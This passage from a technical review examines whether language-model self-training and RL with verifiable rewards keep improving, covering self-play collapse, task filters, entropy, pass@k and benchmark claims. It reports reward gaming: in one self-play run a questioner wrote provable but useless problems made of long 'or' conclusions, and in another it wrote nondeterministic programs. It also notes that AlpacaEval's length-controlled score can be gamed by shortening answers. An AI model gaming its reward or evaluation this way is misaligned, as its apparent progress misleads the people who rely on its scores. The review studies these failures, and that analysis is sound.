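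In a separate study of programming, a model's performance also rose and then collapsed without self-written problems. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models on existing problems with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded only programs that passed automatic tests. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

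Lin attributes the collapse to training too long on a narrow set of successful patterns. A penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent it. The runs with a fixed penalty ended three consecutive 50-step stretches at 7%, 10% and 8%, while the runs without one ended them at 6%, 75% and 22%.

These scores vary too much to measure the model's ability precisely. The run without a penalty ended its first stretch at 6% and began its second at 63%, although the second started from the model the first had produced. The set of problems changed between stretches, which may account for part of the jump. Lin also started a new run from a supposedly collapsed model, taken from step 150 of the long run, and it scored 41% at the start before falling to zero.

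Repeated runs give somewhat better evidence. When Lin chained ten stretches of 20 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at an average of 11.8% over five runs. The average rose to 22.2% over three runs when Lin carried forward the best version from each stretch and shortened the next stretch to end soon after the step at which that version had appeared. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (5.2% to 18.3% and 14.1% to 28.0%). In a single trial, Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family, reached 32.8% and then fell to zero.

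### Checking the tasks before training on them

A self-play loop can reject bad tasks before the solver sees them, or check the solver's answers when giving rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared these two checks in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, again with Qwen3-4B-Base. The task filter runs each program twice and keeps it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times.

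The solver earns its reward either for predicting the program's real output or for agreeing with its other answers, 16 in all. The questioner earns more when the solver does badly, measured against either the real output or the output the questioner gave when it wrote the program.

Pu and colleagues ran the experiment in Python and in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. The table gives percentage accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

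| Task filter | Questioner's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

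With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct predictions. With it off, every Python run collapsed, even when the solver's reward depended on the real output. The questioner had begun to write programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time. The solver can't learn to predict such output, so it learned nothing useful from the reward.

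Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the reward, but their results in the small language show a limit to this. Every valid expression in that language has exactly one whole number as its output, so unpredictable programs can't occur. They argue that the language itself therefore does what the filter does in Python. Without a filter, real outputs were enough to keep accuracy near its starting level, and only the runs that rewarded agreement fell clearly below it. In Python, the filter also relies on running the code, so even the stable runs that rewarded agreement depended on a check from outside the model.

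When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, all 16 of its answers matched within about 200 steps, and almost none were correct. This happened sooner when the questioner used real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a questioner writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The effect on the final result is less clear, since in the small language the run with real outputs ended higher, at 38% versus 18%.

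A few bad tasks did little damage, but a larger share made accuracy on the training task collapse. Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the rejected programs through the filter in runs that used claimed outputs and agreement. Accuracy on the training task was 67.4% with none let through, 66.8% with 5%, 65.1% with 20% and 0.4% with 40%. At 40%, the average over a wider set of tests was still 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% before training, so reporting only that average would have hidden the almost total failure on the training task.

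Even the runs with a strict filter levelled off. With real outputs throughout, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the questioner supplied new tasks. It then rose more slowly as the solver reused stored tasks, and stopped rising at about step 440. In the strictly filtered run without real outputs as rewards, fewer than 1% of the questioner's tasks were entering the training pool by the end. Pu and colleagues found that most of the rejected tasks were not faulty but were the wrong difficulty for the solver. Self-written problems can therefore run out too, and they suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

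Relaxing the filter to get more tasks didn't help. One run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then let 5% of the rejected programs through. At step 450, its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the run that stayed strict. But letting 5% through from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

### Two hundred rounds with a guide

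The best test of whether self-written problems help comes from theorem proving, where a proof checker rules out wrong answers. Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for 200 rounds on their 3,323 Lean problems, starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In each round, the solver attempts every original problem eight times. The questioner writes easier problems for the ones still unsolved, and the solver attempts each of these eight times too.

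A third copy of the model acts as a guide. It scores each new problem for how closely it relates to the unsolved one and how clearly it is stated. The questioner's reward is

reward = difficulty score × guide score.

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver proves the new problem. The score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose the solver proves each of two problems in two of eight attempts, so both have a difficulty score of 0.75. A clear, relevant problem with a guide score of 0.9 earns 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68, while a convoluted one with a guide score of 0.2 earns 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15.

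Without the guide, the questioner only has to produce problems that the solver occasionally proves. It began writing problems that met this requirement but weren't useful, with long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Such a conclusion is true if any one alternative is true, so it can look complicated and still be provable. The share of problems with such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with under 10% in the original set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times their usual length.

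The change became pronounced after about 4 million attempts, halfway through the main run, so a shorter experiment could have missed it. After that, the solver in the run without the guide had many more provable problems to train on but solved fewer of the original ones.

With the guide, the length and form of the problems stayed close to those of the original set. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of original problems solved at least once,

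R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of attempts, R₀ the share at the start and A the level that the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway to A, and B sets how steeply it rises. A was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, because refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed A by about 1.1 points. But the run with the guide was also ahead at every stage.

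The usefulness of self-written problems depended on more than the guide. In the earlier comparisons, the problems helped when they related to something the solver was failing at, and they helped more when the questioner kept learning.

The solver also had to keep its answers varied. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, its answers became so uniform that it proved most problems either every time or never. The questioner gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning too, and the self-written problems added almost nothing.

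The system needed some human help. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they had found. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples made with GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model often failed to give its score in the required format. The guide didn't learn during self-play, and the researchers expect that harder problems would need a guide that does.

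Self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level that the best ordinary reinforcement learning was predicted to reach. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four tries per problem. This doesn't show that the smaller model is the better prover, because by then it had tried each problem more than 900 times.

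The count of problems solved at least once can't fall even if the solver gets worse, so its pass@8 on the same problems is a better test, and that rose steadily throughout the run. Together with the continuing supply of new proofs, this rise is the strongest evidence here that self-play can improve a model for many more than three rounds. But both measures come from problems the solver trained on, so they don't show how well it would prove unfamiliar theorems. The fitted curve also levels off with about 1,100 of the 3,323 problems unsolved, although some of those may be impossible to prove.

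## Does continuous reinforcement learning avoid the plateau?

Online reinforcement learning replaces long rounds with small, frequent updates. The model answers a batch of problems, a verifier scores the answers, training changes the weights slightly, and the updated model answers the next batch. When the verifier checks answers against a known solution or a test suite, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most published runs still saturate, with gains coming mostly at the start, although some changes to the method raise the level of the plateau. Online training should avoid saturation if the cause were training too long on answers from an outdated model.

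### What happens in one step

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with known answers. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 answers. One round of expert iteration by Havrilla and colleagues used about 720,000 answers, all from a single version of the model. The online method would have gone through about 88 successive versions to produce that many.

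Even in online training, answers can come from a slightly earlier version of the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, let the model keep writing answers during training, so training could get up to eight steps ahead of the version that wrote them. In experiments reported in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), reusing each batch of answers for more updates made the model's output lose variety sooner and generally lowered test scores.

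Online methods also learn from wrong answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of G answers to a problem. Each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update, training then moves the weights in the direction

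Σ A_i ∇log p(y_i|x),

which makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem contributes no gradient. The majority-vote training of Shafayat and colleagues stalled on 30 problems for the same reason. A problem that the model solves with probability p produces such a group with probability

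p^G + (1−p)^G.

With eight answers per group, the chance that all are right or all are wrong, which leaves the group without a gradient, is 0.8% if the model solves the problem 50% of the time, 43% if it solves it 10% of the time, and 92% at 1% or 99%. Online training therefore depends on problems the model solves only some of the time, and these can become scarce just as they do in a loop with rounds. Khatri and colleagues excluded groups without a gradient from the batch average, and permanently dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Each change raised their estimate of the accuracy the run would eventually reach.

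### Entropy and the ceiling

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 76% of the gain over 2,400 updates came in the first 200 and 93% in the first 800, so the last 1,600 added only 7%.

The models' entropy fell on almost the same schedule, with 73% of the drop in the first 200 updates. Entropy here is the average of −log p over the word fragments that the model writes. It is high when many continuations are likely and zero when the model is certain of each next fragment. In runs that did nothing to keep entropy up, accuracy R and entropy H followed the relation

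R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the relation implies a ceiling of R = b − a.

With made-up values of a = 20 and b = 60, accuracy is 5.6% at an entropy of 1, 27.0% at 0.5 and 40% at zero. A model that has reached 39% could gain at most one more percentage point, however long it trained.

After fitting the relation to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the relation's constants depend more on the model and the data than on the algorithm.

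A good fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau. Both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if something else caused the plateau. Cui and colleagues say the relation isn't universal, since entropy followed different patterns in studies that used other models or training data the model hadn't generated itself.

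Later experiments further weaken the causal reading. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method lost nearly all its entropy early but still reached 71.0% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test. The best method reached 77.2%, and the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately lowering entropy improved performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse results when entropy collapsed, and also when it exploded, since a model that writes too randomly seldom produces reasoning worth learning from.

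Controlling entropy can still help. Cui and colleagues show that an update lowers entropy when it strengthens word choices that are already likely, and raises it when it strengthens rare ones. Their Clip-Cov method blocks the update for a small random share of the choices that would lower entropy, while their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the choices with the strongest effect. In the developers' own tests, the two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one, according to the *Recipe* page in the documentation of the training library verl.

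Clip-Cov doesn't always prevent collapse in long training. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the length limit, and only 1% still gave a final answer in the required form. Most updates then had no reward differences to learn from, so the model couldn't recover. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such runs, likewise concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't stop every case. It also describes low-entropy runs that were improving, and recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores.

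### Do trained models solve new problems?

A ceiling on pass@1 would matter less if online training kept expanding the set of problems the model could solve at all. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly using trained models that other groups had released. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested models trained for programming, one of them for 832 steps, and models trained for problems with images.

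The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. The largest k in the study was 1,024. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

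Lucky guesses don't explain the result well. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The same pattern appears in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. Lower entropy doesn't fully explain the result either. When the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

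*ProRL* (2025) reports the opposite result after prolonged training. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Measures to keep training stable included entropy control, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and resets of the model. The trained model found solution strategies that its base model had not shown, and its coverage of problems grew.

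These studies differed in model size, training tasks, algorithm and length of training, so their disagreement can't show that longer training is what expands coverage. Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether a model given more training would eventually overtake the base model.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in a single run of 200 steps. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved in one try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark. Coverage can therefore grow without prolonged training, and whether it does depends on the base model, the training data and the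 test. Cheng and colleagues note that large gains, both in *ProRL* and in their own runs, tend to appear where the base model started with low coverage.

A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. If training raises a problem's success rate from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400, its pass@1024 rises from 23% to 92%, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example on easier problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding only after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

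Cheng and colleagues also compared solution strategies on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that the base model would never use that strategy.

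### Why a gain on some problems can cost others

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation for falling pass@k. In the model, each strategy j has a starting probability w₀(j) and an average success rate f(j) over all problems. After training for a time τ, its probability is

w(j) ∝ w₀(j) · e^(τ·f(j)).

Strategies that work on many problems gain probability, and the others must lose it because the total is always 1.

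Suppose one strategy solves 60% of the problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model chooses each strategy half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training raises the probability of the more successful strategy to 90%, pass@1 rises to 58%, but pass@8 falls to 83%, because the model now rarely tries the strategy that solves the other 40%.

Liu proves that if every strategy has some problems that only it can solve, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. The base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k only if the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success. Neither conclusion holds in general. For example, if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, favouring it doesn't lower the success rate on any of them. The theory also takes the strategies and their success rates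 as given, so it can't be used to determine whether a real model invents a strategy or gets better at carrying one out. Under additional assumptions, the entropy relation of Cui and colleagues follows as a special case, which links the falling entropy to the same shift in probability.

### Training too long on solved problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that coverage falls because most updates go to problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 epochs, with eight answers per problem. After five epochs, pass@1 on MATH-500 had levelled off at about 72%, while success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and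 pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

For a problem with success rate p, the effect of a small increase in p on pass@k is proportional to

k(1−p)^(k−1).

At k = 256, this is 256 when p is 0, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 12.5%. Further training on a problem with even a modest success rate can barely raise its pass@256, but it still changes weights that the model uses for other problems.

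When a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, p may be lower than one in eight, because a model sometimes solves a hard problem by luck. Chen and colleagues account for this by averaging over the possible values of p. The expected effect is 8.73 for a problem with no successes in eight attempts and 0.27 for a problem with one, so nearly all the potential for raising pass@256 is in problems with no successes.

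One experiment tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. GRPO would have learned nothing from the all-wrong groups because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves zero when every answer gets the same reward. This experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so training made those answers less likely and left more probability for others.

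Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. This supports their view that a falling total can hide real gains. However, the base model may still have been able to solve the new ones, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

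Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by its expected effect on pass@k and skips those with almost no expected effect. They combined it with a method that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in per cent, for that method with and without BBG.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
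| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Less weight on right answers, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| The same, stopped after 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG, 20 passes | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 and almost exactly preserved the base model's pass@256 on three of the four tests. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three of its 30 problems. The evidence that BBG prevents a loss of coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds coverage, and stopping training early achieves part of the same effect. BBG's pass@1 is also somewhat lower than that of ordinary GRPO, which reached 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench. The experiments covered only 7-billion-parameter models and one training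 set, so the results may differ for larger models or more varied problems.

### Estimating the ceiling from a curve

Khatri and colleagues estimated how far online training can go by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to accuracy on held-out problems. They measured computation in GPU-hours, while Bailey and colleagues, who later used the same curve for their theorem-proving runs, measured it in attempts. At three times the computation needed for half of the eventual gain, the model has made 75% of the gain if the curve's steepness, B, is 1 and 90% if B is 2. A larger B therefore brings the model close to the ceiling sooner after the midpoint, but doesn't raise the ceiling.

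The largest run of ScaleRL, the best method tested, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours and about 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. ScaleRL's estimated ceiling was 61% on held-out problems from the training collection, with an uncertainty of about 2 points based on three repeated runs.

Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling. Small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model had been distorting the updates. Computing the final layer more precisely to reduce these differences raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Different loss functions, larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and a larger model raised it substantially. How the loss was averaged and how the advantages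 were normalised, among other choices, mainly affected how quickly the model improved.

These effects are not additive. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished method, most versions approached a similar ceiling. This partly reconciles their results with the single curve that Cui and colleagues found for three algorithms. The choice of algorithm may matter little among reasonably sound methods, but a numerical fault or a poor loss function can keep a model's performance well below what it could reach.

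A limit on answer length can also produce a plateau, because the model reaches the best score it can get within that length. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), raising the limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens took a 7-billion-parameter model from 55% to 62% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps, after which its score levelled off again. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a model that was stuck below 30% on the hardest AIME problems and rose to 40% after a similar extension.

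### How well the fitted ceilings hold up

The upper limit is the least certain part of a sigmoid fit, because early data contain little information about it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found it too weakly determined in runs of affordable length, and used a simpler curve with no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + s · log(C/C_ref),

where C is the computation spent, R₀ is the accuracy at a reference amount C_ref, and s is a constant slope. On this curve each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, so the gain per GPU-hour shrinks but never reaches zero.

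Cheng and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a curve without a ceiling to the first 200 steps of two runs, then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Both curves fitted the early data almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. The sigmoid has therefore predicted some later results correctly, but a good early fit can't establish that a ceiling exists or where it is.

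Accuracy can also rise again after an apparent plateau. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, it seemed to level off at 30.0%, but resuming training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate raised it to 40.8%, under scoring that was lenient about format. Resuming this way changed both the length of training and the learning-rate schedule, so either could have contributed to the gain.

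Counting steps exaggerates how much longer online training lasts. Cheng and colleagues' 350 steps produced about 2.9 million answers, the same number that Havrilla and colleagues generated in four rounds of expert iteration. Havrilla and colleagues' models had levelled off by about that point. The two studies' models are too different to compare directly, but when Havrilla and colleagues tested both methods, online training ended within a few points of expert iteration. Continuous updating has not been shown to raise the ceiling by itself. Better numerical precision, longer answers and larger models have raised it, and a run that is still improving after thousands of steps may not have reached its ceiling yet.

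## How have the headline claims of self-improvement held up?

The best-known claims about self-training compare self-trained models with a model 30 times larger, with models trained on human-written solutions, or with GPT-4, or report improvement from "zero data". The gains are mostly real, but the comparisons have held up less well because other factors, such as answer length or what the model had learned in pretraining, also affected the scores.

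### STaR and the model 30 times larger

STaR brought GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues called this comparable to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. The half-point gap is negligible, since each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 1,221 questions they used.

But GPT-3 had learned to answer immediately, while GPT-J wrote out its reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-3 would have scored if it had also learned to reason. A more informative baseline for STaR is the same model, GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer immediately. It scored 60.0%, which is 12.5 points lower than with STaR.

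Most of that gain depended on two additions to the loop of keeping right answers and retraining. Zelikman and colleagues placed a few worked examples before each question during fine-tuning, and they used rationalization, which gives the model hints that contain the correct answer. Without the worked examples, STaR reached 69.9% with rationalization and 60.9% without it. The lower score was no better than that of ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, within the test's margin of error.

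The score is probably also slightly too high. It is the best result from the run, and it comes from the benchmark's development set because the test set's answers were not public. Picking the best of several noisy scores favours rounds that happened to do well on those questions.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of correct answers. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above the original model's than below them, and 74% more likely to prefer them to explanations written by people. The researchers think the second result shows how hard it is to get good explanations from crowdworkers, and they warn against reading it as evidence of human-level reasoning.

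The experiment still supports the narrower claim that a small model trained to reason can match a much larger one that answers immediately. The training required 9,741 questions with known answers and a starting model that already had some ability to reason. GPT-2 could not start the self-training loop even on arithmetic.

### How far ReST-EM went beyond human data

*Beyond Human Data* claims in its abstract only that self-training "can reduce dependence on human-generated data", though its title suggests that self-training can do without such data. The experiments support the abstract's claim. Singh and colleagues got better results by training on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, but the smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the larger model's solutions than on its own.

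Self-training replaced only the human-written solutions. People still supplied the problems, their answers or test cases, and the worked examples in the prompts. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation, since any new task would need its own problems and its own way of scoring answers.

Much of the improvement was also available without training. When the original PaLM 2-L generated 64 answers to each MATH question and gave the most common one, it scored 44.0%, higher than the 41.9% that the self-trained model scored with a single answer. The self-trained model scored 48.8% when it also gave the most common of 64 answers, so training still added 4.8 points.

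### Self-rewarding models and GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2

Yuan and colleagues reported that their self-rewarding Llama 2 70B had a 20.4% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, ahead of Claude 2 (17.2%), Gemini Pro (16.9%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was still ahead at 22.1%.

The ranking depends on a judge that prefers long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this preference by adding one sentence to the prompt. Asking GPT-4 0613 to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 15.8% to 23.2%, above that of the self-rewarding model, while asking it to be concise lowered its win rate to 9.4%.

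They then corrected for length with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's choice from three things:

P(model preferred) = σ( a + φ · tanh(d/s) + c · γ_x ).

Here a is the overall difference in quality between the model and GPT-4 Turbo, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the typical size of d. The number γ_x describes how hard request x is for GPT-4 Turbo, and φ and c measure how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The function tanh levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

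Dubois and colleagues calculate the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all 805 requests. If the quality term is −1.5, the length term is 0.5 and the difficulty term is zero, the predicted win rate is σ(−1.0), or 27%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to σ(−1.5), or 18%.

The table shows how the correction affects two of the models that Yuan and colleagues' model outranked and three that write long answers.

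| Model | Average length | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 |

The self-rewarding model's lead over GPT-4 0613 would almost certainly disappear after the correction for length. Dubois and colleagues don't list the model, so its corrected score is uncertain, but its answers had grown to an average length of 2,552, more than twice that of GPT-4 0613. It would have to gain almost 10 points to stay ahead, while the three models in their table with similarly long answers lost between 2.4 and 4.9.

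Length control seems to bring the benchmark closer to human judgement. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. The correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The judge's preference for its own family of models matters less. When Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, the order of the five models they compared stayed the same.

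A longer answer may be better because it contains more, and length control can remove some of the credit for that. Length control can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 12.2%, even with a safeguard against this trick.

Longer answers don't explain all of self-rewarding's gains. Wu and colleagues found that the plain self-rewarding loop raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate by 10 points over four rounds. The claim that a model can improve by judging its own answers has therefore held up better than the claim about GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues found little improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

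Despite its name, the loop also had outside help. A separate model wrote requests, and the researchers had Claude 2 compare saved versions of the model during each round to decide when to stop training, so Claude 2 helped select the model that later ranked above it.

### What "zero data" leaves out

In self-play, "zero data" means people supply no problems or answers for the training loop. Chen and colleagues' survey of recursive self-improvement describes such methods as starting "from nothing but a base model". But a base model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including human-written mathematics and code. Self-play can turn that knowledge into better answers, so an improvement doesn't show that the model learned mathematics from nothing.

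The published comparisons do show real gains. In tests by Li and colleagues, R-Zero and Absolute Zero both raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base. But Absolute Zero also got information from executing code. R-Zero had no such outside source, and it lost some or all of its early gains in longer runs.

The self-play run that kept improving for longest was the 200 rounds of theorem proving by Bailey and colleagues. It was far from "zero data", since it relied on existing problems, a proof checker and a guide model prepared with human help. There is good evidence that a model can produce useful practice problems for itself, but much less evidence that it can keep doing so without a fixed set of goals or an outside check.

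Most of these experiments also start from Qwen models, which complicates their results because some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the reward contains no information.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

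*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two versions of the Qwen model. Random and deliberately incorrect rewards clearly raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They either barely helped Llama or made it worse. The gains were marginal for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained further.

It is surprising that random rewards have any effect. If a coin toss decides every reward, each answer's advantage in GRPO averages out to zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations for why they don't:

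- GRPO limits the size of each update, a step called clipping. Clipping may prevent the updates from cancelling, and so strengthen habits the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.
- The model may have seen the test problems during pretraining, and training may make it more likely to recall their answers.
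- The effect may depend on the strength of the model. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* singles out prompts as a difficulty. One of the experiments omitted the usual instruction to box the final answer, and Qwen-Math is very sensitive to such details. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores, and argues that evaluations probably underestimate their starting accuracy. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning the expected format, as in the first round of Song and colleagues' experiment.

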